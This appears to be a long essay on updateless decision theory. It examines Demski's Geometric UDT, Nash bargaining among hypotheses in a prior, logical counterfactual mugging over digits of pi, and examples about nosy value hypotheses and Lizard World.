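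The agent pays more often when the ten muggings depend on ten different digits. Each of the 1,024 possible combinations of parities is now a party to the bargain, disagreement still leaves every party with zero wealth, and the agent chooses in advance the digits on which it will pay. Adding a digit to the list takes $100 from a party if that digit is even and gives it $10,000 if the digit is odd. This raises the product of the parties' wealth as long as every party had more than about $101 beforehand. With eight digits on the list, the unluckiest parties still have $200, so the agent adds a ninth. A tenth would leave nothing for the party whose digits are all even, which would make the whole product zero. The agent therefore pays on nine digits. (If it learns the digits one at a time, it can do better by paying on the tenth too, unless the other nine were all even.) Demski finds muggings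 on separate coins more tempting than repeated muggings on one coin, which fits the agent paying nine times here but only five times when all ten muggings depend on one digit.

However, an agent can get the same results without bargaining, because maximising a product is equivalent to maximising an average of logarithms. An ordinary updateless agent with even odds and logarithmic utility, which values an extra dollar less the richer it is, would also accept five offers on one digit and pay on nine of ten separate digits. Many people value money in roughly this way. Their unease about paying Omega every week may come from imagining their savings run out rather than from anything to do with impossible worlds. Demski stipulates that each dollar is worth the same to his agent, so the bargain makes the agent more cautious than its own preferences would.

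### What happens if the parties fail to agree

It is hard to justify putting the disagreement point at zero wealth. If the parties negotiated and failed to agree, the even counterpart would still have its $1,000. Counting that money as a benefit of the agreement is what allows the agent to give half of it away. The even counterpart then ends up with $500, less than under the updateful policy, which is the outcome Geometric UDT was meant to prevent. Demski's two essays therefore give different results for his own example. Under his 2024 sketch, the agent accepts two offers out of five, but under his 2025 rule it accepts none if each side of the coin is represented in the bargaining.

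Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have the same difficulty with moral theories. They point out that the theories bargain only metaphorically, so there is no obvious fact about what would happen without an agreement, and one can only choose a disagreement point that leads to sensible advice. One suggestion is "doing nothing", which in logical mugging means refusing to pay. Another is the "anti-utopia point", which gives each party its worst result from any available option. They also consider the "random dictator point", which is what each party could expect if a lottery, weighted by probability, picked one of them to decide alone.

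| Disagreement point | One mugging | Ten muggings on one digit |
|---|---|---|
| Updateful refusal | Refuses | Accepts none |
| Each party's worst available result | Pays with probability ½ | Accepts five |
| Lottery over who decides | Pays with probability ½ | Accepts five on average |
| Zero wealth, starting from $1,000 | Pays | Accepts five |

With the anti-utopia point, the even counterpart starts from the result of always paying and the odd one from the result of never paying. Nash's rule then selects the midpoint, whether Omega asks for a hundred dollars or a million. The lottery also always gives the midpoint, so neither the anti-utopia point nor the lottery is sensitive to the size of the stakes in the way Demski wanted. Zero wealth is, because it stays fixed while the offers grow, but it is the hardest of the four to defend as a description of disagreement.

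A party might also try to improve its position by making disagreement worse for the others. Treutlein discusses Nash's later model, from 1953, in which the players choose what they will do if talks fail. In one of his examples, two players get 3 each by pursuing their own interests. One of them can threaten an action that would cut its own payoff to 2 and the other's to −3. If this threat becomes the disagreement point, the threatened player ends up with 2.5, less than the 3 it would get with no deal. Treutlein thinks that rational agents should refuse to give in to threats, and that threats matter even less when the parties never communicate. This counts in favour of the updateful disagreement point, where each counterpart does what is best for itself.

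Treutlein also argues against using self-interested behaviour as the disagreement point. In another of his games, three players get 5, 5 and 15 by pursuing their own aims. The two poorer players could cooperate and get 8 each, which would leave the third with 5. No agreement that guarantees the third player 15 can give the other two 8 each, so they would do better to break away. This is a serious problem for his distant civilisations, but not for hypotheses in a single agent's prior, because they can't leave the bargain and follow a policy of their own.

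### Weighting and dividing the seats

With gains g₁, g₂ and so on, and honest probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the weighted version of Nash's rule maximises

g₁^p₁ × g₂^p₂ × …

Harsanyi and Selten (1972) had already used a product of this kind in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*, which extended Nash's theory to people who don't know exactly whom they are dealing with. For example, a buyer might negotiate with a seller whose costs are either high or low, and only the seller knows which. The high-cost seller and the low-cost seller are then two "types" of one player, each with its own payoff. The solution maximises a product over all the types of both players, and Treutlein explains that the exponents are the types' prior probabilities.

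This is a close precedent for bargaining between logical possibilities. Only one type of seller exists, but the other type still affects the terms because the buyer has to make an agreement without knowing which type it faces. In logical mugging, however, the agent has no other party to bargain with, and only the agent itself, at its starting standpoint, doesn't know the digit.

One of Harsanyi and Selten's axioms requires the solution to stay the same when we divide a type into two with the same options and payoffs and share its probability between them. In the ten muggings on one digit, with disagreement at zero wealth, suppose someone replaces "even" with two hypotheses, "even, and the next digit is below 5" and "even, and the next digit is 5 or more". The next digit affects nobody's payoff. Without exponents, the even side's wealth now appears in the product twice, and the agent accepts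 three offers instead of five. If we split "odd" instead, it accepts seven. With exponents, a single factor to the power ½ becomes two identical factors to the power ¼, which leaves the product unchanged, so the agent still accepts five. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this property clone independence.

Weighting also makes the amount the agent pays depend on its beliefs about the digit. If p is the probability of even, the product is highest at about n = 10 − 10.1p. An agent that is 90 per cent sure of even accepts one offer, and an agent that is 90 per cent sure of odd accepts nine. An expected-utility maximiser would accept all ten either way. Because of scale invariance, we can measure the gains in units small enough to make them all larger than 1 without changing the outcome. This resolves one reader's worry about Demski's proposal, that raising gains smaller than 1 to a power would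 give unlikely hypotheses too much influence.

Nash's axioms don't require these exponents. Myerson (1984), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information*, generalised Nash's solution in a different way, using axioms that include "probability-invariance" and "random-dictatorship".

Exponents can correct for splitting a party into identical halves, but not into halves with different interests. With or without weights, the agent pays Omega if both parities share a seat and refuses if each has its own. With separate seats, the parity that would lose by paying vetoes the deal, because no party may end up below its disagreement point and changing an exponent doesn't remove the loss.

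With ten muggings on ten different digits, dividing the hypotheses once more can make a large difference. Suppose the disagreement point is again updateful and there are initially two hypotheses, which settle only the first digit. If the agent pays on the other nine digits, the expected gain under each hypothesis is 9 × $4,950 = $44,550. The party with the even first digit can easily afford another $100, so the agent pays on all ten. Demski had vaguely imagined that the parties might accept some muggings as part of a larger bargain like this one.

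If the hypotheses are divided further, into 512 that settle the first nine digits, the worst-placed party loses $900 on those nine but expects to gain $4,950 on the tenth. It is still $4,050 ahead, so the agent still pays on all ten digits. If they are divided once more, into 1,024, then under one of them every digit is even. Any payment leaves that party worse off, so the agent pays on none. The party has a probability of less than one in a thousand, but weighting does not weaken its veto.

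The agent could try to satisfy this party by refusing only when all ten digits are even. But then a party with exactly one odd digit gets no reward for it, because Omega checks what the agent would have done if that digit had also been even, and the agent would have refused. That party would lose by paying on its other nine digits, so it objects too. The same reasoning applies to parties with two odd digits, then three, until no payments are left.

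Demski is right that weighting makes the solution "less dependent" on how we divide the prior into hypotheses, but the division still matters. His hypotheses in *Geometric UDT* are about what people value, or about which prior is correct, and the agent remains updateless within each one. A hypothesis about values that leaves the digit of pi open would include both parities, so the agent would pay Omega. It would also keep paying every week for the same digit, which is what originally made Demski uneasy. Giving each parity its own seat in the bargaining would stop all of these payments, including the first.

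### One decision or all of them

Like the two trades in the earlier digit example, the mirror-image mugging goes ahead only if the parties bargain over both offers at once.

Bargaining more widely can benefit everyone. Garrabrant's *Respecting your local preferences* gives the example of a person who might be in any of five worlds, numbered 1 to 5. In each, the person can spend time playing video games or pressing a button that may save the world. The button is twice as likely to work in world 2 as in world 1, three times as likely in world 3, and so on. The part of the person that wants to save the world has two-thirds of the bargaining power, and the part that wants to play has one-third.

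If the two parts bargain separately in each world, the person spends two-thirds of the time pressing the button in every world. If they make a single bargain across all five worlds, the person presses the button all the time in worlds 3, 4 and 5 and plays all the time in worlds 1 and 2. Total playing time rises from 1⅔ worlds' worth to 2. Total pressing time, weighted by how well the button works in each world, rises from 10 to 12. Both parts do better because each gives up time in the worlds where the other has more to gain.

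Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this sensitivity against Nash's rule. Nobody can bargain over every decision at once, and no smaller set of decisions is obviously the right one, so they think a usable theory should give much the same advice for a wide range of sets, a requirement they call "small-world consistency". Nash's rule fails this requirement. Maximising expected moral value meets it, provided that the moral theories agree that the decisions can be valued separately.

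A bargaining agent that meets Omega has to know which other deals belong in the bargain before it can tell whether to pay. If it overlooks a mirror-image mugging on the same digit, it refuses both predictors and misses out on $9,900, whichever parity the digit has. Looking further ahead doesn't always help, because a deal on another digit may not compensate the party that loses on the first. Suppose one predictor asks for $100 when the first digit is even, another asks for $100 when the second digit is odd, and each pays $10,000 in the opposite case. If the hypotheses settle both digits, the party with an even first digit and an odd second one would pay twice and receive nothing, so it vetoes both deals even though the offers look balanced overall.

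## Does bargaining stop one hypothesis from dictating what the agent does everywhere?

In the ten muggings, the party whose digits are all even, however improbable, can stop every payment to Omega. Demski wants hypotheses to have strong protection because the ordinary updateless rule gives them none. Under that rule, a possibility with enough at stake can determine what the agent does in all the others, including the actual one.

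### Lizard World

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* illustrates the danger with Lizard World. Suppose an agent's prior gives even odds to Earth and to Lizard World, where the lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake. They give the agent a large reward if its policy matches an updateful agent's. They make an exception for conduct aimed at the reward itself, since acting on that incentive is already a kind of counterfactual mugging. The agent is on Earth, where Omega offers the usual gamble on a coin. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 on Earth. If the lizards' reward is worth more than that, the ordinary updateless agent refuses Omega, even after it has seen that it isn't in Lizard World.

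Even if the prior gives Lizard World only one chance in a million, a reward of about $5 billion has the same effect. An updateful agent would disregard Lizard World after seeing no lizards, but an updateless agent never changes its weight. No-mega, from the replies to Nesov, works in much the same way. Demski argues that we can't leave such worlds out, because an agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it is in, and a broad prior such as the universal distribution gives many crazy worlds some probability. The claim that an updateless agent pays Omega therefore assumes that nothing else in its prior matters more.

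One reader objected that ordinary agents have this problem too, since they might believe in a god who rewards people after death for never eating apples. Demski agreed, but thought updateless agents were significantly worse off because they have to deal with the lizards as well as the god. Another reader suggested that for every world that rewards some behavior, there may be another that punishes it. Demski admitted that he had overstated his case, but doubted that everything would cancel out.

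A different remedy is to let the agent update late. Under a principle Demski calls Eventual Learning, the agent always acts on beliefs it held some time ago, and that earlier time keeps moving forward. It can stay updateless about recent news, but it would eventually disregard the lizard worlds and stop paying Omega every week over the same digit. Demski doesn't insist on this principle, and he imagines a critic replying that an agent that expects to update has a reason to rewrite itself so that it won't. He also wondered whether bargaining could solve the problem, on the grounds that lizard worlds are "too greedy" and a fair prior shouldn't give them very much.

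### Puppies and rainbows

*Geometric UDT* presents the same difficulty with values in place of lizards. Some people think that a superintelligent machine should be updateless, and also that it should learn what people value because nobody can write it all down. Demski asks whether it can do both. In his example, people are equally likely to value rainbows or puppies. If they value rainbows, a universe full of rainbows is worth 100, and if they value puppies, a universe full of puppies is worth 90. The machine can tell which they value within three seconds of being switched on.

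The answer depends on whether the hypotheses are nosy. A hypothesis about values is nosy if it also assigns value to what happens in worlds where a different hypothesis is true. (Demski credits the idea and the name, "nosy neighbors", to Diffractor.) In the fully nosy case below, each hypothesis gives the thing it ranks highest the same value in both worlds.

| Policy | Expected utility without nosy hypotheses | Nosy: score if people value rainbows | Nosy: score if people value puppies | Expected utility with nosy hypotheses |
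|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rainbows | 50 | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always puppies | 45 | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| What people in each world value | 95 | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| The opposite in each world | 0 | 100 | 90 | 95 |

If no hypothesis is nosy, meaning that none cares what happens in worlds where it is false, the best policy is to find out what people value and make it. The machine then behaves as if it had updated, although its weights on the hypotheses never change. If the hypotheses are fully nosy, "always rainbows" wins by 100 to 95, and the machine makes rainbows even when it can tell that it is in puppy-world.

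One nosy hypothesis is enough to cause this. Suppose only the rainbow hypothesis is nosy, and it values a rainbow in puppy-world at a fraction k of one at home. "Always rainbows" is then worth 50 + 50k, which is more than 95 when k is above 0.9. That is a lot of concern for another world, but the threshold would fall to 0.1 if the machine could make only 10 puppies' worth of value instead of 90, or if the rainbow hypothesis had a probability of 90 per cent.

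Demski raised a possible limit on nosiness in his 2018 exchange with cousin_it. A hypothesis that values what happens in other worlds might have to value its own world less, as if its total concern were fixed. If the rainbow hypothesis had to split its concern equally between the two worlds, each universe of rainbows would be worth 50 to it, and learning would beat "always rainbows" by 70 to 50. But if both hypotheses are nosy and both split their concern, "always rainbows" wins again, by 50 to 47.5. The definition of a utility function also doesn't require a fixed total.

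### How one world can contain facts about another

It may seem impossible to write down a nosy hypothesis, because a utility function scores a world by what is true in it. Demski's single function for uncertain values counts puppies only in puppy-world, so it is hard to see how it could count puppies in rainbow-world.

Demski's answer is that some of the facts in a world are about other worlds. Puppy-world might contain a fact about what the machine would have done in rainbow-world. Anyone who doubts that such facts exist can instead imagine somebody in puppy-world running a detailed simulation of rainbow-world and getting a result. Mathematics may be enough without a simulation. If a precise description of rainbow-world exists, then what happens there follows from the description, so it is a mathematical truth that holds in puppy-world too. Demski calls such propositions "windows to other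 worlds". His simplest example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. Someone who cares what happens in the Game of Life in the abstract, and not just on the screen in front of them, already has nosy values.

A hypothesis can also be nosy because of the facts it posits. For example, Omega might live in puppy-world, simulate what the machine does in rainbow-world, and create or destroy puppies accordingly. The puppy hypothesis would then favour certain conduct in rainbow-world even though it values only the puppies in puppy-world. Lizard World has the same structure.

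In 2018, cousin_it thought that nosy values were irrational and not worth modelling. cousin_it's example was someone who learns from Zeus that cows have feelings, and concludes that eating them would be wrong even if Zeus had said they had none. cousin_it contrasted this with someone who learns the same thing from a computer, and thinks that eating cows would still have been wrong if a glitch had made the computer say otherwise. The second person isn't nosy, since they only recognise that evidence can mislead. But another participant defended some nosy preferences, arguing that if a mathematical universe contained an agent that had decided torture was good, it wouldn't be obviously irrational to hope that a stray cosmic ray reversed its goals.

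That example makes it hard to dismiss nosiness altogether. Demski considers giving nosy hypotheses zero probability, but rejects this because human values may well be nosy. He proposes that the hypotheses bargain instead.

### What the bargain does

The disagreement point is the updateful policy, under which the machine makes whatever people in its world value. This policy gives the rainbow hypothesis a score of 100 and the puppy hypothesis 90. Bargaining rules out "always rainbows" because it would reduce the puppy hypothesis's score from 90 to 0.

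In the fully nosy case, no deal is available except the disagreement point. Let s be the number of universes' worth of resources that the machine spends on rainbows across both worlds, from 0 to 2. Utility is 100s under the rainbow hypothesis and 90(2 − s) under the puppy hypothesis. Only s = 1 gives them at least their disagreement utilities of 100 and 90, so the disagreement point is Pareto-optimal. The machine keeps learning, which lowers its expected utility by 5 units compared with the ordinary updateless policy.

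This protection is a little fragile, because learning is not the only policy with s = 1. Making puppies in rainbow-world and rainbows in puppy-world gives the same scores, as does tossing a coin to choose one of the two and making it in both worlds. Nash's rule ranks all of these equally, so the machine learns only if it keeps the updateful policy when no deal improves on it. The tie breaks in favour of learning if both hypotheses' utilities give even slightly more weight to their own worlds.

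A variant with invented numbers leaves more room for a deal. Suppose rainbow-world has the resources for 100 rainbows or 180 puppies, and puppy-world for 200 rainbows or 90 puppies. Each rainbow or puppy is worth one unit to a fully nosy hypothesis that values it, whichever world it is in.

| Policy | Rainbows in both worlds | Puppies in both worlds | Gains over disagreement | Expected utility at 50–50 |
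|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people in each world value | 100 | 90 | 0 and 0 | 95 |
| The opposite in each world | 200 | 180 | 100 and 90 | 190 |
| Always rainbows | 300 | 0 | 200 and −90 | 150 |
| Always puppies | 0 | 270 | −100 and 180 | 135 |

Under the Nash bargain, rainbow-world makes puppies and puppy-world makes rainbows. This swap gives both hypotheses twice as much as before. Any further shift towards one hypothesis lowers the other's gain by twice the percentage that it raises the first one's. An ordinary updateless agent would also choose the swap at even odds. But if the honest prior gave rainbows a 70 per cent chance, "always rainbows" would be worth 210 and the swap 194, so the ordinary agent would fill both worlds with rainbows. With the honest probabilities as exponents, the bargain barely changes. Rainbow-world spends 5 per cent of its resources on rainbows, and puppy-world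 still makes only rainbows.

### Whether the people of puppy-world should accept the swap

After the swap, puppy-world contains 200 rainbows and no puppies. People there care about puppies, and the machine knows it. In return, rainbow-world contains 180 puppies. But if puppy-world is the actual world, rainbow-world is only a description, and its puppies exist in the sense that they follow from that description. The people of puppy-world are in much the same position as someone who pays Omega over a digit of pi.

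Fully nosy people should accept the swap, since to them 180 puppies elsewhere are better than 90 at home. If they value a puppy in the other world at a fraction k of one in their own, the swap gives them the equivalent of 180k puppies instead of 90, so they should accept only if k is above one half. Few people who say they love puppies have formed a view about k. The guarantee in *Geometric UDT* covers each hypothesis, judged by the values that hypothesis describes, so it protects people only if one of the machine's hypotheses describes them correctly. If they care only about their own world and the machine has considered only the nosy version of their values, it will take away 90 puppies and count this as an improvement. They keep their puppies if the machine has a separate hypothesis for people like them and can recognise them.

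One reader proposed avoiding the bargain by having the designers tell the machine to match the values it observes in the people around it, rather than satisfy some set of values everywhere. The machine would then always learn. But this decides in advance that people's values aren't nosy, or that the machine should ignore the part that is. It therefore leaves out concern for suffering elsewhere. When Demski suggested calling hypotheses without nosiness "nice neighbors", another reader thought this a bad name for neighbors who don't mind if everyone around them is being tortured. Even so, if the nosy part of our values mostly concerns worlds that don't exist, ignoring it may be less risky than letting the machine make trades based on it.

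### Should the machine just make rainbows?

cousin_it, whose earlier discussion with Demski had inspired the proposal, thought the ordinary updateless machine was right. If both hypotheses are fully nosy, neither cares which world it is in, so there is no reason to find out. The machine should make rainbows because they are cheaper.

Demski would accept this if an even mixture of rainbows and puppies were the best account of our preferences, but not if the even odds expressed uncertainty about our true values. cousin_it replied by supposing that the odds do express uncertainty, but that both candidates for our true values are fully nosy. That seems to bring back the case for rainbows, since each candidate could be satisfied just as well in the other's world. Demski answered that "always rainbows" would be an avoidable catastrophe if people loved puppies. In an earlier draft, which he left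 below his reply, he partly accepted the objection, writing that the case for tying a machine's values to ours relies on our values not being nosy. The draft breaks off as he begins to justify that assumption differently.

His main argument was that Geometric UDT is better by our true values, whatever they are. But as in the digit example, the ordinary updateless policy can do better. If people value rainbows, it gives them 200 and the bargain gives them 100. The bargain guarantees only that it will do no worse than an updateful machine under either hypothesis.

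That is a kind of insurance. In this example, it gives up only 5 units of expected utility out of 100 to prevent the machine from ignoring people's true values altogether. The ordinary updateless machine is also very sensitive to its prior here. It fills both worlds with rainbows if it gives the rainbow hypothesis a probability above 9/19, and with puppies if the probability is lower, so a change from 48 to 47 per cent would reverse what it does in both worlds. People who had guessed those odds, and how many puppies are worth a rainbow, would have good reason to accept the small loss. If they trusted their estimates, they would find cousin_it's advice hard to reject.

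cousin_it also offered a diagnosis. People who dislike the all-rainbow policy may not be uncertain about some fixed right answer. They may want to follow a good process for working out what to value, and a properly built machine would follow that process too. On this view, the mistake is to describe people as having a 50–50 gamble between two goals, and the bargain only limits the damage.

### Parties that cannot gain

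A more technical weakness of the Nash product is that a single zero makes the whole product zero. *Geometric UDT* points out that two exactly opposed hypotheses will always produce zeros. Suppose the production example also includes two nosy hypotheses, one favouring as many paperclips as possible across all worlds and the other as few as possible. Any change in the expected number harms one of them, so neither can gain under an acceptable policy. The swap would double the rainbows and the puppies without affecting the paperclips, but its product is 100 × 90 × 0 × 0 = 0. The product with no deal is also 0, so the rule ranks them equally. Using probabilities as exponents doesn't help, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero.

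This happens only if the opposition is complete. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe Jane, who is torn between a theory that favours creating more happy people and an anti-natalist theory that opposes creating any. If each theory controls half of her savings, one half pays for fertility treatment and the other for contraception, and the effects cancel out. But both theories assign some value to bed nets that protect children from malaria, so a bargain between them can put all the money into bed nets, which is what Kaczmarek and colleagues think Jane should do. If one theory were the exact negative of the other, the bed nets would be as bad according to one as they were good according to the other.

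Demski's warning is about enemies, but a hypothesis with nothing to gain causes the same problem. If a hypothesis's utility depends only on its own world, a well-informed updateful machine already achieves the best available result there. No deal can improve on that result, so the hypothesis's factor is always zero. One such hypothesis would make the rule indifferent to every trade among the others.

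An obvious repair is to exclude from the product any party that can't gain, while still requiring that no deal harm them. This works mathematically, because if each remaining party gains under some acceptable policy and loses under none, a lottery over those policies gives all of them a gain. The product can then be positive, and in the paperclip example the machine makes the swap.

However, the excluded parties can still veto a deal. We can replace the paperclip hypotheses with one that dislikes rainbows, wherever they are, exactly as much as the rainbow hypothesis likes them. This new hypothesis is true only in a barren world where the machine can make nothing. The number of rainbows must then stay at 100, because more would harm the new hypothesis and fewer would harm the rainbow hypothesis. The best remaining deal has rainbow-world make 180 puppies, while puppy-world divides its resources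 evenly and makes 100 rainbows and 45 puppies. The scores for rainbows and puppies change from (200, 180) to (100, 225). The rainbow hypothesis therefore gains nothing from bargaining, even if the probability of the opposing hypothesis is only one in a billion.

A broad enough set of hypotheses includes the exact negative of every utility function in it. Demski expects this to be common when designers use machine learning. A model that can represent a scoring formula can usually represent its negative too. When every utility function is paired with its negative, no Pareto improvement is possible, so no deal can improve on the updateful policy. The agent would still learn what people value, but it would lose every benefit of being updateless.

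### A winning coalition

For this extreme case, Demski suggests that the policy might have to be Pareto-optimal only for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, which the designers would choose so that it very probably includes human values. Hypotheses outside the coalition would have no veto, so if the one that dislikes rainbows were outside, the machine could make the full swap again.

Choosing the coalition's members is difficult. A coalition can't include both a utility function and its exact negative, or the original problem returns. If the prior treats the two as equally likely in every case, a coalition can contain at most half the total probability, which is far from "very probably". The designers therefore need a prior that already heavily favours human values over their opposites. That seems achievable for the cruder cases, since we already know that people generally dislike being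 tortured. It is harder when hypotheses are only roughly opposed and people are unsure which one matches their values.

The machine could instead study people for a while, exclude the hypotheses that had become very improbable, and then bargain among the rest. But that is updating, and someone would have to decide when it should stop. Excluding the true hypothesis would also be a serious mistake, because hypotheses outside the coalition have no guaranteed minimum. People could then fare as badly as those who love puppies do under "always rainbows".

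### Two losses, and gains smaller than one

A reader of Demski's post noticed two other faults in the formula and guessed correctly that both are easy to fix. One is that the product of two losses is positive. In the original fully nosy example, suppose the machine can also choose to make nothing. Each hypothesis then loses everything it had at the disagreement point, and the product is (−100) × (−90) = 9,000. Every acceptable policy has a product of zero, so under the formula as written, the machine would leave both universes empty. The usual rule that no party may end up worse off than at the disagreement point, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also impose, prevents this.

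Scale invariance already resolves the other worry, which is about gains below 1 in the weighted version. Suppose two hypotheses have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Policy A gives them gains of 0.5 and 0.1, and policy B gives each of them 0.4. The weighted products are about 0.426 for A and 0.4 for B. Measuring every gain in units a hundred times smaller changes the products to 42.6 and 40, so A still wins by the same ratio. A hypothesis's influence depends on how much the product changes when its gain does. Doubling the likelier hypothesis's gain multiplies the product by 1.87, and doubling the other's multiplies it by 1.07, whether the gains are above or below 1.

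### The lizards again

Bargaining does protect Earth from some lizards. Suppose the lizards reward the agent for burning its harvest on Earth. An updateful agent on Earth wouldn't burn it, so Earth keeps the harvest at the disagreement point and would lose by agreeing to burn it. The bargain therefore rules out burning the harvest, however large the reward. Moral philosophers call the corresponding problem "fanaticism", where a theory with enormous stakes dictates what to do even though hardly anyone believes it. Kaczmarek and colleagues say their bargaining approach dissolves this problem.

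The lizards in Demski's original example are harder to deal with because they reward updateful conduct. The updateful policy is the disagreement point, so they pay in full if no deal is struck. If one bargainer represents the Earth hypothesis for both outcomes of the coin flip, paying Omega would bring it $4,950 in expectation, but the Lizard World hypothesis would lose its reward. Lizard World therefore vetoes the payment, even if the reward is one cent and the probability of Lizard World is one in a million. An ordinary updateless agent would ignore such a small and improbable reward.

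Rescaling each hypothesis's utilities before adding them up does better in this case. If the better policy under each hypothesis scores 1 and the other scores 0, the agent pays Omega whenever it thinks Earth is more likely than Lizard World.

| Rule | Lizards reward refusing Omega | Lizards reward burning the harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary expected utility | Refuses Omega if the reward is large enough | Burns it if the reward is large enough |
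| Nash bargain, updateful disagreement point | Refuses Omega for any reward | Never burns it |
| Expected utility after rescaling | Refuses Omega only if Lizard World is likelier than Earth | Burns it only if Lizard World is likelier than Earth |

In the published version of their paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compare bargaining with a method of this general kind for moral theories. They find that both have many of the advantages people hoped bargaining would have, and they don't settle which is better. Rescaling has a drawback, since it gives a hypothesis with a cent at stake as much influence as an equally likely one with a fortune at stake. A winning coalition without Lizard World would also let the agent pay Omega, but the agent would have to exclude the lizards without using the fact that it can't see any.

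## Can an agent that does not yet know the logic carry out such a bargain?

In the examples so far, we wrote down the hypotheses, how well each policy would do under each one, and what would happen without a deal. An agent that hasn't done the mathematics has to work these out for itself. Its later selves, who have done the mathematics, then have to keep the agreement.

### What would follow if the digit were even

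Suppose the digit of pi is odd. To bargain, the agent needs to know what each policy would lead to if the digit were even. With a coin, it can keep everything before the toss the same, change the result and work forwards. But there is no moment at which a digit of pi could have come out differently. If the digit were even, the calculations that produce pi would have to give a different result, and it is unclear whether the predictor's computer would still run. Ordinary logic doesn't help, because anything follows from a falsehood.

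Philosophers have tried to describe reasoners who don't see everything that follows from what they know. In the 1960s, Ian Hacking proposed treating a statement as possible for a person if they don't know it to be false. In the 1970s, Jaakko Hintikka defended "impossible possible worlds", which contain a contradiction but look consistent to a reasoner who can't reason far enough to find it. Either idea lets the agent put both an even world and an odd world on its list.

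The agent still has to decide what else is true in the even world. Suppose the predictor's program contains the instruction "if the digit is even, pay 150". The agent needs only a step or two of logic to conclude that the predictor pays. But if every step of logic holds in the even world, so does the calculation showing that the digit is odd, and the contradiction returns. If no steps hold, the payment doesn't follow. So the agent has to allow enough steps to derive the payment, but too few to derive that the digit is odd.

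cousin_it's rule for logical mugging, which prefers whichever statement has the shorter proof, sets a limit of this kind. Proving something absurd about the even world takes roughly as many steps as calculating the digit, so the agent can trust conclusions with much shorter proofs. That is enough for a single mugging. But the hypotheses strike better deals when they bargain over many decisions at once, and working out what a policy would bring over a lifetime may take far more steps than calculating the digit. Proof lengths also depend on what the agent already has in store. One reader of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* pointed out that known theorems cost nothing to use, so two agents, or one agent at different times, can have different ideas of what depends on what.

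Logical probabilities might seem to make this possible. An agent that uses logical induction prices both "the digit is even" and "the digit is even and the predictor pays". If these prices are 50 cents and 45 cents, the probability that the predictor pays, given an even digit, is 90 per cent. Both prices go to zero once the agent learns that the digit is odd, but an updateless agent can keep using the old ones.

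But such a ratio measures only what an even digit would be *evidence* for. Suppose the agent's starting standpoint includes the output of a quick program that usually gets such digits right, and the program printed "odd". An even digit would then be evidence that the program is faulty. If the agent also uses the program to manage its savings, it will expect its counterpart in the even world to be poor and will bargain accordingly, even though the digit's parity has no effect on the savings. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Wei Dai lists the choice between conditionals of this kind and counterfactuals among the problems he considers mostly wide open. The agent faces the same problem with policies it won't follow, since logic also settles what its own program will do.

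Errors that would make no difference to an ordinary updateless agent can harm a bargainer. In the digit example, each unit given up on odd brought the even counterpart 1.5. Suppose the agent wrongly puts this at 1.2. The ordinary agent still gives up everything on both sides, but the Nash bargainer maximises (120 − 100x)(1,000x − 100), so x falls from 0.8 to 0.65. Scale invariance helps a little, because misjudging all of one counterpart's payoffs by the same factor does not change the bargain. The agent only has to get the proportions right, but in a contradictory world the agent partly decides even those.

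### How much logic to forget

Dai asked, about the two maximisers, whether an agent should set aside even the fact that 1 + 1 = 2. A practical reason not to is that without simple arithmetic the agent couldn't add up expected utilities or multiply gains, so it couldn't work out any bargain. The agent's standpoint therefore has to include enough logic to negotiate, but this requirement rules out very few standpoints.

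cousin_it's never-revised "logical prior" would let the designer's ignorance settle the matter, because a machine would keep whatever prior its creator built in. Whether the machine pays Omega would then depend on what its creator happened to have looked up. A reader worried that two machines that would otherwise have cooperated might fail to do so because their creators had fixed their priors at different moments. cousin_it thought a logical prior was very likely the right answer to "what kind of AI should I write?", but saw that Dai was asking the harder question of which decision theory to follow oneself. A person who asks that has no designer's ignorance to inherit.

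A machine that always treats a digit as a fair coin toss is also easy to exploit, because a swindler can calculate a few digits, choose an even one and collect $100. One reader suggested looking at how Omega chose the fact. If Omega tossed a coin to decide whether an even or an odd digit would win, this reader would pay even when the digit was as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4. Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updatelessness about logic, suggests a similar safeguard in which Omega asks the agent for a random number before the agent knows what it is for. These safeguards work by adding real chance, which gives the agent a frequency to use as its weight and leaves less need for a bargain.

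Demski finds logical mugging about as compelling as the coin version when the digit is very far into pi, and less compelling as the digit gets closer to the beginning. He connects this to track records, since we trust the odds in a story about Omega most readily when the offer belongs to a long series of similar ones. Distant digits seem to provide such a series, with even and odd about equally common. Among the first ten decimals, seven are odd, and many people know several of them by heart. But this explanation relies on frequency. As Demski says, the bargaining idea has nothing to do with repetition, and counterparts whose worlds differ in the third digit would negotiate exactly like counterparts whose worlds differ in the trillionth.

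Small changes in the standpoint can also have a larger effect on a bargainer than on an ordinary updateless agent. In the ten muggings on ten digits, with a separate party for each combination of parities and the updateful policy as the disagreement point, the party whose digits are all even vetoes every payment. But if the agent already knows at its standpoint that the first digit is odd, a policy of paying if that digit is even costs the remaining parties nothing and brings each of them $10,000. Even the party whose other nine digits are all even, which loses $900 on them, is still $9,100 ahead, so the agent adopts a policy of paying on all ten.

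| What the agent knows at its standpoint | Ordinary updateless agent | Nash bargainer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the ten digits | Pays on all ten | Pays on none |
| The first digit is odd | Pays on all ten | Pays on all ten |
| The first digit is even | Pays on nine | Pays on none |

Knowing one digit therefore changes what the bargainer does about nine others that have no connection with it.

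### Handing the bargain to a stronger reasoner

Even when the standpoint and payoffs are settled, Scott Garrabrant argues, carrying out the policy is much harder for an agent that is updateless about logic than for one that is updateless about coins. In the usual simple models, the agent knows all of logic from the start and only learns things like how a coin landed. It can write down what to do after each observation, and its later selves can follow the instructions without having to think. An agent that learns logic as it goes has later selves that are cleverer than it is. It can't list what to do after every possible proof, so it in effect chooses a complicated program to run in the future.

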